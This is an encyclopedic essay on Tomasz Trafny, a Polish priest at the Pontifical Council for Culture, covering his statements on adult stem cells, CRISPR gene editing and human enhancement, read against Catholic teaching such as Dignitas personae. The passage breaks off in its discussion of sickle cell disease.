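# Tomasz Trafny on transhumanism and human enhancement

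## Who Tomasz Trafny is and what the enhancement debate is about

Tomasz Trafny is a Polish Catholic priest and philosopher. In 2006 he took charge of the Science and Faith Department of the Pontifical Council for Culture, the Vatican office for dialogue with culture and science. Between 2011 and 2021 he helped to run five international conferences there on medicine, science and culture. In related interviews and press statements he spoke about stem cells, gene editing and, more briefly, human enhancement. His remarks are part of a larger dispute over whether medicine should only heal people or also improve them. Transhumanists, who want technology to overcome limits such as ageing and finite intelligence, think it should do both. Catholic writers object to much, but not all, of what they propose. Trafny's part in the dispute is small and incompletely documented, and he does not discuss transhumanism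 by name in any text found so far.

### Career

Trafny was born in Darłowo, Poland, studied philosophy and theology at the Catholic University of Lublin, and became a priest of the Lublin archdiocese in 1996. According to Vatican Conference 2018's biography, *Msgr. Tomasz Trafny* (2018), he served as a parish assistant in Kazimierz Dolny and as chaplain to a hospice for the terminally ill and to the Medical University of Lublin. He did postgraduate work in philosophy at Lublin and then at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome. He is not on record as connecting his later talk of patients and suffering to his time at the hospice.

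John Paul II founded the Council for Culture in 1982. Its science work ran largely through STOQ (Science, Theology and the Ontological Quest), a joint project with Rome's pontifical universities. STOQ grew out of the Galileo Commission, which re-examined the Galileo affair for the Vatican, and a jubilee for scientists in 2000. According to a press release reprinted in Catholic News World's *Vatican Co-Sponsors Conference "Exploring the Mind, Body and Soul"* (2021), the Council later promoted a foundation under Vatican law to continue the project through research, conferences and publications. Trafny was the project's executive director from 2006 to 2012 and directed its book series. He then became secretary of the foundation's scientific committee and general secretary of its board. By 2021 the two sides of the partnership overlapped, because the foundation's vice president was Robin Smith,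 an American physician and executive whose own foundations organised the conferences with the Council.

A later biography, Vatican Conference 2021's *Monsignor Tomasz Trafny*, adds that he sat on the advisory board of the John Templeton Foundation from 2014 to 2016. Templeton is an American philanthropy that funds work on science and religion, and it paid for the science-and-faith discussions at the 2021 conference. The biography's list of interests is longer than the 2018 one and adds philosophical anthropology, the philosophical study of what a human being is, "in the context of contemporary science", with biology, regenerative medicine and the neurocognitive sciences as examples. Regenerative medicine repairs or replaces damaged tissue, often with stem cells. According to the biography, Trafny has also written more than thirty papers and co-written or edited three books.

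His post in 2026 is unknown. The last dated record of him is from October 2021, when The National's *Tomasz Trafny at The Holy See* (2021) showed him at the world's fair in Dubai as deputy commissioner general of the Vatican pavilion. He did not keep that role for the next fair, in Osaka, for which the Holy See Press Office (2023) named two other priests as vice commissioners. The Vatican merged his old office into the Dicastery for Culture and Education on 5 June 2022 (Catholic-Hierarchy, *Dicastery for Culture and Education*). He is not on the list of the dicastery's officials in GCatholic's *Dicastery for Culture and Education*, last updated in April 2026, but the list runs only from the prefect down to the bureau chiefs. He could hold a lower post there, or one in Poland.

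### What an official's interview is worth

In the Catholic Church, the pope and the bishops teach, and the officials of the Curia, the Vatican's administration, assist them, so much of what comes out of the Vatican is not Church teaching. At the Second Vatican Council, the bishops asked Catholics to judge how firmly a pope means something by the kind of document he chooses, how often he repeats the point and how he phrases it. An encyclical, a pope's open letter to the Church, ranks high by that test. Leo XIV's encyclical on artificial intelligence, *Magnifica humanitas*, is 42,000 words long, according to Science Friday's *Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, and the Vatican science advisors* (2026). A speech to visitors is also papal teaching but carries less weight. One example is *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants at the International Conference* (Francis, 2018), in which he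 greeted doctors and scientists at the close of a meeting that Trafny had helped to organise.

The Vatican's doctrinal office also teaches, with the pope's approval. Its instruction on bioethics, *Dignitas personae*, is dated 8 September 2008. Opus Dei, a Catholic organisation, describes it in a summary as doctrinal and meant to help form consciences. In 2025 the office issued a note on artificial intelligence together with the successor of Trafny's Council.

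An interview with a department head has no such standing. No Catholic has to agree with it, and if it conflicted with *Dignitas personae*, the instruction would take precedence. The interview is still evidence of how an informed official understood the questions and what his office wanted the public to hear. That evidence needs careful reading, because Trafny tends to say "we" and mean the Council or the organisers, which makes his private opinion hard to separate from the office's position.

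Inferring Trafny's views from Church documents is also unreliable. As a priest he presumably accepts the Church's doctrine, but a document he did not sign does not show how he would apply that doctrine to a memory drug or a brain implant.

By Trafny's own account, a place on the programme did not imply agreement with the speaker's views. Before the first conference, he said that it would include supporters of research on embryonic stem cells, which the Catholic Church opposes because it destroys embryos, so that they could "explain the reasoning behind their position" (Vatican Radio, *Vatican, US firm to host congress to promote adult stem-cell therapy*, 2011). The speakers announced for 2021 included the geneticist George Church and the ageing researcher David Sinclair, but their inclusion does not by itself mean that the organisers shared their views.

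### Therapy and enhancement

Therapy is an intervention meant to cure, prevent or relieve a disease or disability, while enhancement is meant to raise a healthy person's capacities above what health requires. In conversation with Camosy in *Moral transhumanism*, the philosopher Joseph Vukov similarly defines enhancement as "anything aimed at taking humans beyond normal, healthy functioning". Both definitions classify an intervention by its aim, and both run into difficulty because they depend on a notion of health.

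Doctors give growth hormone to children whose bodies make too little, and almost everyone would call that therapy. In 1990 the paediatricians David Allen and Norman Fost described two eleven-year-old boys, each on course for an adult height of about 160 centimetres. One lacks growth hormone because of a brain tumour. The other makes a normal amount and is short because his parents are very short. By the definitions above, the same injections are therapy for the first boy and enhancement for the second. Yet without treatment both will be equally short and face the same teasing, and neither is responsible for his height. If the reason to treat the first boy is the disadvantage he faces, it applies to the second boy too.

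One reply is that medicine exists to treat diseases, not disadvantage in general. If shortness alone were a disease, treatment would never end, since somebody is always in the bottom one per cent. That seems right as far as it goes, but regulators have not held to it. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved growth hormone for children whose shortness has no known cause, provided they are among roughly the shortest 1.2 per cent for their age and sex. A statistical cutoff replaced the usual diagnosis, and a child slightly above it counts as healthy.

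Vaccination is also hard to classify. A vaccine gives a healthy person resistance he did not have before, which sounds like enhancement, but it counts as therapy because its purpose is to prevent disease. A drug that slowed ageing might count as therapy for the same reason, since it could prevent cancer, dementia and heart disease.

The distinction is still useful. Setting a broken leg is clearly therapy, and choosing an embryo for intelligence is clearly enhancement. But anyone who welcomes therapy and distrusts enhancement needs to explain how to judge the cases in between, because the two labels alone are not enough to decide them.

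### Transhumanism and Catholic anthropology

Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and bounded intelligence. In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, quoted in Catholic News Agency's *What is transhumanism?* (2025), its adherents affirm "the possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition through applied reason". They want widely available technologies that would "eliminate aging" and greatly increase people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. Wide availability is part of the definition, though critics often picture the movement as a project for the rich. The Transhumanist Declaration, a short statement of principles first drafted in 1998, also calls for research into the risks of new technology and for broad personal choice about using it. Many transhumanists avoid the word "immortality",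 which sounds religious to them, and speak of greatly lengthened life. Their proposals range from selecting embryos for intelligence to brain implants for healthy people and the transfer of a mind to a computer. A person can favour a particular enhancement without being a transhumanist, as a student might who takes a stimulant before an exam.

Catholic anthropology is the Church's account of what a human being is: a unity of body and soul, made in the image of God, as Genesis says, with a dignity that does not depend on abilities. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) treats intelligence as an essential aspect of that image, alongside the biblical call to "till" and "keep" the earth, so applying one's mind to nature is part of being human and not a revolt against God. Because body and soul are a unity, the body is not a vehicle that the real self could leave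 behind. Catholic News Agency therefore objects that digital immortality would preserve, at best, a copy of data about someone who has died. If dignity does not depend on abilities, a man with advanced dementia has as much of it as his doctor, and no enhancement could give either of them more. Catholics also hope for the resurrection of the body, so they do not look to engineering for the final answer to death. Theologians are still working on this account, most recently in the International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026).

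These two outlooks conflict less directly than one might expect. A transhumanist can accept that frail and fit people have equal dignity and still want a drug that sharpens memory, just as a Catholic can accept it and still want glasses. Equal dignity rules out very little by itself, so the case against a particular enhancement needs a further premise, such as that it destroys embryos, treats a child as a product, or teaches people to look down on the weak. Catholic News Agency, which reports on the Church but does not speak for it, accepts that safe improvements in cognition or health "can contribute to a good life if used wisely", and denies only that they can ensure moral or spiritual growth.

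The harder disagreements are about whether a person could live on in a machine after the body dies, and whether there is a human nature that enhancement should leave intact. Trafny touched on the second question in 2018, when he warned of "creating a new type of human being" in an interview that SIR published as *Health and scientific research*.

### Trafny's known statements

Apart from one co-written book, the record of Trafny's views consists mostly of short interviews and single quotations in press releases and news reports, nearly all in English. The 2018 interview with the Italian Catholic news agency SIR has five answers and runs to about a page in English. He comes closest to discussing transhumanism in a one-page signed essay from 2021, which mentions "other means of human enhancement" alongside gene editing and artificial intelligence.

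Others around him wrote explicitly about transhumanism. Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, the Council's president, discussed it in Italian in *«Transumano» o «postumano», purché resti umano* (2019) and in Spanish in *Una mirada panorámica y simbólica sobre el transhumanismo* (2022). In Poland, Roszak's *Nowy człowiek* (2024) set Thomas Aquinas against the promises of transhumanists, and two priests, Stanisław Warzeszak and Tomasz Kraj, contributed essays on genetic engineering and the limits of genetic enhancement to the Polish Academy of Sciences volume *Dwugłos Nauki* (2016). The Council's best-known voice on artificial intelligence was its secretary, Bishop Paul Tighe, whom Green (2022), in *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*, calls one of the Vatican's leading figures in that field. A limited search in Polish, Italian and Spanish found no comparable text by Trafny, though one may exist,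 most likely among his thirty-odd papers.

The main dated items are these:

- May 2010: a short statement on the Council's collaboration with NeoStem, an American stem-cell company then under Robin Smith, in Vatican Radio's *Breakthrough* (2010).
- 16 June 2011: remarks at a Vatican press conference announcing the first of the five conferences, in a report by the Vatican Information Service (2011).
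- 12 October 2011: an interview, in Catholic News Agency's *Vatican stem cell endeavor with US company in full swing*.
- Autumn 2011: an interview given with Smith at NeoStem's New York offices, in National Catholic Register's *Vatican, N.Y. Firm Connect on Bioethics*.
- The week before the November 2011 conference: a quotation on embryonic stem cells in a radio report carried by WMRA, an American public station.
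- 8 November 2011: a statement at the press conference on the eve of the meeting, in the Italian bulletin of the Holy See Press Office (2011).
- November 2011: a brief quotation on the partnership with NeoStem, from the Associated Press (2011).
- June 2012: the presentation to Benedict XVI of a forthcoming book by Trafny, Smith and the medical journalist Max Gomez, in a report by Vatican Radio (2012).
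- November 2012: two phrases on the Council's mission, in an announcement of the second conference by Vatican Radio (2012).
- 2 April 2013: *The Healing Cell*, by Smith, Gomez and Trafny, published in the United States.
- April 2018: the interview with SIR, given during the fourth conference.
- 15 April 2021: one sentence in the English press release for the fifth conference, which Catholic News World reprinted. The Council's own announcement of the same day is the Holy See Press Office's *Press Release of the Pontifical Council for Culture* (2021).
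- 8 May 2021: a recorded talk at the fifth conference under the title "Overview and Observations", on the programme in Vatican Conference 2021's *The Relationship Between Mind, Body and Soul Roundtable*. No transcript has turned up.
- 2021, after the conference: two sentences on mind, body and soul in the Cura Foundation's *Cura LifeLines Newsletter 2021* (2021), and in the same issue the signed essay, Trafny (2021), in *Following the Path of Dialogue Between Science and Faith for Humanity*.

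## Adult stem cells and the aim of healing, 2010 to 2013

Trafny's earliest dated remarks come from a press briefing in New York on 26 May 2010, where he and Robin Smith announced a partnership between the Council and her company, NeoStem. The partnership concerned adult stem cells, which doctors take from the tissues of people already born. According to the International Vatican Adult Stem Cell Conference's *The Initiative*, the partners' own account, this was the Vatican's first contract with an outside commercial venture to advance stem-cell research. Most of the work was to go through two charities, NeoStem's Stem for Life Foundation and the Council's STOQ International.

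Trafny also announced that STOQ International would put one million dollars into the partnership. Reports disagree about what the money was for. Winfield (2011), in *Vatican, biotech firm host adult stem cell meeting*, described a five-year initiative to promote adult stem cells. According to an NPR report, WRVO's *Vatican To Host Stem Cell Research Conference*, the money was going to a new joint foundation, while Dimond, a biotechnology journalist, counted it as support for research on a cell that NeoStem had licensed. Smith told the Los Angeles Times that the Vatican was not investing in her company, as quoted in the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Does Horrible Job of Being Anti-Science*. The transplant doctor John Wagner, who spoke at the first conference, later wrote in *The First International Vatican Adult Stem Cell Conference* that the Church had said its money was mainly for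 public education. Public education is the most likely main use because it fits the role of the charities, but no itemised account has turned up.

The partners held their first conference on 9–11 November 2011 and their second on 11–13 April 2013, both in the Vatican. Scientists, company executives, clergy and patients spoke at each.

### Trafny's reasons

In the NPR report, Trafny said the project began with a conversation among Vatican officials about which technologies would shape society. He said they chose adult stem cells because the cells had medical potential and "can change our vision of human being[s]".

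Between 2010 and 2013, Trafny gave three reasons for the work. First, he hoped in 2010 for "a breakthrough that can relieve needless human suffering", and in 2013 he called helping the sick part of the Church's mission. Second, the research destroyed no embryos. "We don't see reason why we have to sacrifice human lives," he told NPR, when other technologies "do the same without harming anyone". Third, he saw a duty to study how science changes culture. "Our duty is to help the Pope understand dynamic tendencies within contemporary society," he told the National Catholic Register in 2011.

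He developed the cultural reason most fully in a statement of 16 June 2011, printed in the Holy See Press Office's *Conferenza stampa di presentazione del convegno sulle cellule staminali adulte* (2011). He expected regenerative medicine to change how people perceive the human being as well as how doctors treat degenerative disease. He cited the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who called medicine the most scientific of the humanities and the most humane of the sciences. He also mentioned that people were living longer, which raised questions about care and pensions. He treated longer life as a fact that society had to plan for and did not say whether medicine should pursue it.

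According to the Vatican Information Service's *Church Supports High Quality Ethical Investigation* (2013), Trafny said that the organisers had begun with "understanding, knowing, and studying" and by April 2013 also sought "to have a cultural influence on society". These aims can conflict, because an office that promotes a technology has a reason to play down the technology's unwelcome effects.

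### The source of the cells and the purpose of the treatment

Adult stem cells can form fewer tissues than embryonic stem cells, which can form every tissue of the body. Mesenchymal cells from bone marrow, for example, can make only bone, cartilage and fat, according to the *Nature* editorial *Smoke and mirrors* (2013). A narrow range can be an advantage, as the biologist John Gurdon suggested in Vatican Radio's *Nobel Prize winner speaks at Vatican Adult Stem Cell conference* (2013). Cells that can become anything can also grow into tumours called teratomas.

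Adult cells also had a clinical record by then. Doctors used them in marrow transplants for leukaemia, in new skin for burns and in repairing corneas. For other organs the evidence was weaker. In *Medycyna regeneracyjna w świetle relacji między nauką a religiami*, Dulak (2012) reviewed trials in which heart-attack patients received their own marrow cells. The method seemed safe and sometimes helped, but the benefit was usually brief and poorly understood.

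Scientists can also make cells as versatile as embryonic stem cells without using an embryo. Shinya Yamanaka, who shared the 2012 Nobel Prize with Gurdon, reprogrammed ordinary adult cells into an embryonic-like state. Biologists call the reprogrammed cells induced pluripotent stem cells, "pluripotent" meaning able to form all the body's tissues.

The Church holds that an embryo is a human life nobody may take, so *Dignitas personae* rejects taking stem cells from a living embryo. A Catholic commentary, *The Vatican Invests in Stem Cells*, lists the sources the Church accepts: adult tissue, reprogrammed cells, umbilical cord blood and miscarried fetuses. It adds that the Church's only condition on medical developments is that they not kill human beings. That is a fair summary of the rule on stem cells but an overstatement about medical developments in general, since *Dignitas personae* judges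 non-therapeutic genetic engineering separately.

This rule restricts the source of the cells but not their use. Suppose a healthy runner asks a laboratory to multiply stem cells from his own leg muscle and return them so that he can run faster. This is enhancement, but the rule allows it because no embryo dies. Yet the rule would forbid a treatment made from a destroyed embryo, even if it were plainly therapy and a diabetic child's only hope.

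Trafny was presumably thinking only of patients. But in a 2013 interview with Catholic News Agency, reprinted in the National Catholic Register as *New Book Shows Adult Stem Cells as Medical ‘Paradigm Shift’*, he said the Church supported adult stem-cell therapy because it destroys no human life and so breaks no ethical norm. Taken literally, that reason also covers a runner seeking enhancement. Other speakers did not separate healing from enhancement. Tommy Thompson, a former US health secretary, told journalists in 2011 that adult stem cells could "supercharge our bodies and wipe away disease", according to the Holy See Press Office.

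Benedict XVI set broader conditions when he received the participants in 2011. Hamel (2011) reported in *Vatican conference raises awareness of adult stem cell advances* that the pope asked that research serve "the integral good of the human person and the common good of society" and that its benefits reach people whatever their means. A Catholic could use these conditions to argue against the runner's request, for instance if such treatments drew doctors away from the sick, but this would need a further argument, which Trafny did not make.

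### A Hippocratic oath for laboratory scientists

On 8 November 2011, the day before the first conference, Trafny told journalists that the organisers wanted to look at stem cells from a different angle than the usual bioethical one. They would consider the medical research alongside philosophy, theology and education, and ask what it might mean for the future of man. Such questions matter for enhancement because they remain open even when the research involves no embryos. But he named no standard for answering them. If a study showed that regenerative medicine makes people less willing to accept old age, the organisers would still need to decide whether that was bad.

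His one example of a "provocative" question was whether the Hippocratic oath should cover all the life sciences. His reason, in the Vatican Information Service's English version, was that "not only doctors but also laboratory scientists" could now intervene in every phase of human life. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, worried about weapons, had suggested an oath for scientists in his 1995 Nobel Peace Prize lecture. The International Vatican Adult Stem Cell Conference's *Conference Schedule* (2011) lists a half-hour slot on the question for Phillip Sloan of the University of Notre Dame. Trafny is not on record as answering it himself.

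What would such an oath mean for a scientist if the runner asked for help? In the traditional text, the physician swears to treat the sick for their benefit, to keep them from harm, and to give no deadly drug or means of abortion.

If the oath allows the scientist only to help the sick, she must turn the runner away. She must still refuse him if the oath also allows prevention, such as work on vaccines, because he wants speed, not protection from disease. On this reading the oath forbids enhancement, but only because it was written on the assumption that medicine is for illness, which a transhumanist would reject.

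The promise to avoid harm gives a less disputed answer. Sharon Porter, a patient who spoke at the 2011 conference, had systemic scleroderma, an incurable disease that hardens the skin and internal organs. Doctors removed some of her stem cells, destroyed her immune system and used the cells to build a new one. Such a dangerous procedure can be reasonable for someone that ill, but not for someone who wants to win races, so the scientist would need much stronger evidence of safety before helping the runner. But this objection would disappear if the treatment became as safe as a blood test.

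Catholics would probably extend the clause on abortion to the destruction of embryos. That would repeat the existing rule on sources and allow the use of the runner's own cells.

Laboratory work also raises a difficulty that the original oath did not face, because a doctor makes promises about the patient in front of her, while a laboratory scientist may never meet a patient. A team that learns how to regrow muscle may be trying to help boys with muscular dystrophy, but a sports clinic could use the same findings to treat a healthy runner. A scientist on the team can promise not to treat the runner herself, but she cannot promise that nobody else will use her results to do so, and an oath that required this would stop much research on disease. A workable oath would have to cover what scientists knowingly help to do and include a separate clause on whether improving healthy people is wrong.

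### *The Healing Cell* and ageing

The first conference led to *The Healing Cell*, a popular book by Smith, Trafny and Gomez published in April 2013, with a foreword by Cardinal Ravasi and Benedict's address to the conference. Its publisher promised an account of treatments that repair hearts, restore sight, cure diabetes and "stop the march" of diseases such as Alzheimer's. This promise went far beyond the medicine of the time, when no stem-cell treatment stopped Alzheimer's. The Genetic Literacy Project's *New stem cell book highlights the patient perspective* (2013) excerpted a favourable review, which noted that some of the patients' stories end badly.

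According to the National Catholic Register's report on the book, adult stem cells repair or regrow tissue damaged by injury or ageing. Repairing a worn-out heart ordinarily counts as therapy. Repeatedly repairing every organ might also lengthen life, but the published descriptions of the book do not promise this. Smith and Gomez went further in a later book, written without Trafny. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An Exploration of the Potential of Stem Cells*, that book suggests such treatments may "slow or reverse the aging process itself". Because Trafny wrote the 2013 book with Smith and Gomez, no single claim in it can be attributed to him alone.

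The second conference devoted most of its last morning to ageing. The International Vatican Adult Stem Cell Conference's *Conference Schedule* (2013) lists a talk called "Can Aging be Reversed?" and a panel on Laron syndrome, a form of dwarfism in which cancer and diabetes are rare. Trafny and Smith shared the closing remarks, but no text of them has been found.

### The commercial partner and the case for embryonic research

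The journal Nature called the 2013 meeting "a shamelessly choreographed performance". Its editorial accused the organisers of parading sick children before cameras and leaving no time for questions, and the Vatican of ignoring the harm that false hope does. Three of the speakers, who worked with both adult and embryonic cells, replied in *Moving towards a detente in the stem cell debate* (2013). They said that the meeting had included patients' concerns and that nobody there had questioned balanced regulation. The second point contradicts Nature's claim that many speakers clearly opposed strict rules. The three conceded that religion, business and science need independence from one another.

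The programme supports part of the complaint. A NeoStem vice president shared a session on heart therapy with a patient whose programme entry named AMR-001, a treatment that Smith had promoted to journalists in 2011. An investment bank analyst moderated the panel comparing heart therapies. Trafny defended the partnership by saying that the Council had investigated NeoStem and found a "very clear ethical statement" and an interest in culture that other companies lacked. That may settle whether the company would use embryos, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest, because a company that sells treatments gains when the Vatican presents them as promising.

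The organisers allowed some criticism. At the 2011 conference the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, a supporter of embryonic research, attacked the hype around adult stem cells and the advertising of doubtful therapies. That year an article from the Vatican newspaper, posted on the Holy See's website, also warned against mistaking a new trial for a proven cure. Wagner still noticed a relative silence about embryonic cells, although Trafny had promised supporters of embryonic research a hearing.

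Sean Morrison, a stem-cell researcher in Texas, gave WRVO's listeners a serious argument for embryonic research. Nobody yet knew which cells would lead to treatments, he said, and closing off one line of research could deprive patients of a cure. Smith countered by citing 4,300 trials of adult cells and 26 of embryonic ones. But doctors had used marrow transplants for decades, while biologists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Caplan (2009), in *Finally, a coherent stem cell policy*, also blamed US funding limits for the slow start of embryonic research. The gap has since narrowed. In 2025 Viviane Tabar and colleagues reported that they had given twelve people with Parkinson's disease nerve cells grown from embryonic stem cells. The transplants appeared to survive and caused no serious side effects.

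Tadeusz Pacholczyk, a priest and neuroscientist at the National Catholic Bioethics Center, had a better reply than Smith's. He granted that embryonic cells would probably yield treatments and said the question was whether anyone should use them. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Not Wrong to Fund Research Based on Ethics* (2013) also treated the dispute as ethical, not scientific. Trafny made the moral argument too, but he joined it to the claim that other technologies "do the same". If that claim is false, destroying embryos could still be wrong, but avoiding it would leave some illness untreated, and Trafny did not discuss whether patients should bear that.

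### The very small embryonic-like cells

In 2010 Trafny said he was "particularly excited" about NeoStem's technology involving very small embryonic-like stem cells, or VSELs. Mariusz Ratajczak of the University of Louisville had reported finding these cells in bone marrow, and NeoStem held the exclusive licence. Ratajczak's group described them as pluripotent, which would mean that an adult's own body could supply cells with the range of embryonic ones. The US National Institutes of Health also awarded NeoStem about $1.2 million to study the cells for bone repair.

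Three months after the second conference, a Stanford team under Irving Weissman published a test of the claim, *Do pluripotent stem cells exist in adult mice* (Miyanishi, Mori and colleagues, 2013). The team sorted mouse marrow by the published markers, looked for cells with the reported abilities, and found none. Most of the particles that matched the description held too little DNA to produce other cells, according to the research funder's summary, and the candidates did not form the spheres typical of embryonic cells. Martin Pera, a stem-cell scientist in Melbourne, told Cane, in *A Wild Stem Cell Chase*, that the results "cast strong doubt" on pluripotent VSELs in marrow. Rüdiger Alt, who had worked on the cells, called it "the end of the road for VSELs", the Progress Educational Trust reported.

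Proponents continued to argue in *Very small embryonic-like stem-cell optimization of isolation protocols* that researchers had isolated similar small cells from several tissues by different methods. The Stanford study was also limited to mice. Cancedda and Mastrogiacomo (2024), in *The Phoenix of stem cells*, leaned towards the existence of pluripotent cells in adult tissue but called it "a very debated issue". The stem-cell blog The Niche concludes that VSELs "probably aren't real", partly because only a few laboratories can find them. That is a strong reason for doubt, given that the cells were first reported two decades ago.

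The failure leaves Trafny's objection to destroying embryos intact but weakens his claim that adult cells could already do what embryonic cells do, since VSELs were NeoStem's main candidate for that role. Yamanaka's reprogrammed cells, which also come from adult tissue, now support the claim much better. A laboratory could use them to treat disease or to try to improve a healthy person, and the rule on sources would permit both.

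## Gene editing and the warning about a new type of human being, 2018

The fourth Vatican conference, on 26–28 April 2018, included an hour-long panel on gene editing. Gene editing raises the question of enhancement more directly than adult stem cells do, because a changed gene can give a child a trait that neither parent has. SIR interviewed Trafny before Pope Francis received the participants on the last day, and Trafny's final two answers are his clearest known statement on the subject.

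The programme in the Pontifical Council for Culture's *Unite to Cure* (2018) lists Trafny for five minutes of opening remarks on 27 April. He did not sit on that evening's panel on gene editing, which included the heads of three biotechnology companies, the geneticist George Church and the Chinese biologist Duanqing Pei, but no speaker for the Catholic Church.

### How CRISPR works and why its price mattered

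CRISPR is a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. Its classic form combines a protein that cuts DNA, usually Cas9, with a short strand of RNA that matches the target and guides the protein there. Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell repairs the break. If the cell simply rejoins the ends, it often drops or adds a few letters, which can switch the gene off. If scientists also supply DNA with the sequence they want, the cell may copy that sequence in at the break.

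In 2020 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University tried to correct a gene for blindness in human embryos, but the repair failed in about half of them. Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that some embryos lost the whole chromosome that carried the gene. A newer method, base editing, nicks only one strand of DNA and swaps a single letter, so the cell has less damage to repair.

A laboratory needs only a new guide to aim CRISPR at a different gene, whereas older tools required a new protein for each target. Trafny told SIR that editing had until recently taken "huge financial resources" and sophisticated laboratories, but that CRISPR was "bound to become accessible across research centres". Samarth Kulkarni, who ran CRISPR Therapeutics, likewise told the panel that the tool had "completely democratized" the field. Davies reports in *Scientists and Patients Preach Medical Progress at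 the Vatican* that George Church was more restrained, calling CRISPR three to four times as efficient as earlier tools.

Trafny mentioned CRISPR's accessibility when he called the technique controversial and potentially risky, but he did not explain why accessibility mattered. It likely mattered because a few funders can monitor a few expensive laboratories but not hundreds of cheap ones.

Cheap editing tools also make the most difference to embryo editing, the use that worried Trafny most. Treating a patient remains expensive because doctors have to get the editor into the right organ, and gene therapies routinely cost millions of dollars per patient, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). An embryo is at first a single cell in a dish, and Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the embryo-editing company Preventive, estimated that editing one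 could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

### "Germline mutations"

In SIR's English text, Trafny describes CRISPR as "the targeted correction of germline mutations". This definition is wrong, since CRISPR works in any cell and can disable healthy genes as well as correct faulty ones. It also fits poorly with the panel, which discussed somatic treatments. These would change DNA in body cells, so the patient's children would not inherit the change. The Next Web's *How the Vatican approaches gene editing, life extension, and stem cell research* (2019) specifies that the treatments would target tissues such as blood and not reproductive cells.

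If Trafny meant germline editing, which changes eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the result, he was speaking warmly of something his Church had called illicit ten years earlier. More charitably, he may have meant correcting what doctors call a "germline mutation", a fault that a patient inherited and carries in every cell, rather than one that arose later, for instance in a tumour. Correcting such a fault in the patient's blood is somatic editing. At the end of the same answer, Trafny spoke of treating diseases "caused by genetic disorders", which suggests that he had inherited illness in mind. The translator may also have made an error, and no Italian text has turned up to check. The sentence is too unclear to count as support for editing embryos.

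### What would remain if editing were safe?

Trafny said that CRISPR was potentially risky, but that "we focus on the benefits" for people with genetic disease. He then said that "we must ask ourselves how far we can go", and warned that editing might set "our internal biological structure off-balance" or create a new type of human being, perhaps "genetically designed" and with "enhanced human traits".

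Trafny's worry about balance makes most sense as a point about safety. Many genes have more than one function, so a change that removes one problem can cause another. For example, a single copy of the sickle cell mutation protects against severe malaria, so a family in a malarial region that removed it would lose that protection. If long testing showed that a given edit had no such harmful effects, this objection would no longer apply to it. The worry is harder to read as a claim that the body's natural order deserves respect whatever the medical result, because sickle cell disease is itself a product of unaltered biology, and Trafny plainly wanted to cure diseases of that kind.

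The warning about a new type of human being would still apply if editing were perfectly safe, but it is vague. If the "type" depends on traits, very little that anyone can now do would count, since a child edited to be as tall as people who are already tall would not be a new type of human being. If it depends on design, the warning covers any child whose parents picked his genes, even for a modest advantage. The word "designed" favours this second reading, but Trafny gave no reason why design is wrong. One common reason is that the child must live with another person's idea of what he should be. Defenders of enhancement answer that nobody chooses his own genes and that parents already shape children through schooling. That is a fair reply, though a child can reject his schooling in a way that he cannot reject his genes.

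Trafny also said that the Council intended to "accompany" the developers "without erecting new barriers". Accompanying them does not in itself set a limit. His wording left existing prohibitions in place, but the promise does not fit easily with his question about how far to go, since any further limit would have no effect unless somebody put up a barrier.

Accompaniment can influence people who would ignore a condemnation. Francis continued this approach in August 2021, when he appointed CRISPR's inventors, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences (Catholic News Agency, 2021). The appointments gave the Vatican expert advice, but the two scientists do not control what companies do with their invention.

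Pope Francis spoke more firmly about limits than Trafny did. In his address of 28 April, published in the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the participants in the International Conference* (2018), he praised research on cures and noted that science could now modify human DNA. He then recalled the principle that "not everything technically possible or doable is thereby ethically acceptable". He said scientists had to respect certain limits, but did not specify them or distinguish somatic from germline editing. Robin Smith, Trafny's co-organiser, also left the question open in Rome Reports' *On health care* (2018), where she asked who should draw the line. She claimed that people could already pick their children's intelligence, but this was not possible, and in 2026 geneticists still criticised commercial predictions of embryos' IQ as inaccurate.

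### The 2008 instruction

The Vatican's doctrinal office had already criticised "the attempt to create a new type of human being", in which man tries to take the place of his Creator, in paragraph 27 of its instruction *Dignitas Personae* (2008). The key words of Trafny's warning are the same in English, so he was probably echoing the instruction, although he did not cite it.

Paragraphs 25 to 27 distinguish between uses of genetic engineering, which the interview does not do. Somatic treatment is licit in principle if its purpose is strictly therapeutic, the patient consents, and the risks are proportionate to the disease. Germline therapy is illicit "in its current state" because it may harm descendants and because editing an embryo requires in vitro fertilisation, which the Church rejects for separating conception from the sexual union of husband and wife.

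Better technology could remove only the objection about harm. The two objections leave a small gap, however. Under paragraph 25, germline therapy also includes treating the reproductive cells of a child or an adult. If doctors could safely correct a man's sperm-forming cells, and he then conceived a child with his wife in the ordinary way, neither objection would apply.

The Vatican objected to genetic changes without a medical purpose for reasons that do not depend on safety. It argued that such changes would encourage contempt for people who lack the favoured qualities, that any judgement about which changes are improvements would be arbitrary, and that some people would end up imposing their will on others. These arguments are better than the phrase Trafny borrowed, because critics can examine the harm described in each. The charge of arbitrariness is persuasive for height or temperament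 but much less so for resistance to a lethal virus, which almost everyone would call an improvement.

### Sickle cell disease and a chosen trait

Sickle cell disease illustrates the scope of Trafny's criteria. A person who inherits the mutation from both parents makes haemoglobin that clumps and bends the red blood cells, which causes pain, organ damage and often early death. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration approved its first CRISPR treatment, Casgevy. Doctors remove some of the patient's blood stem cells, edit them, clear the marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited cells.

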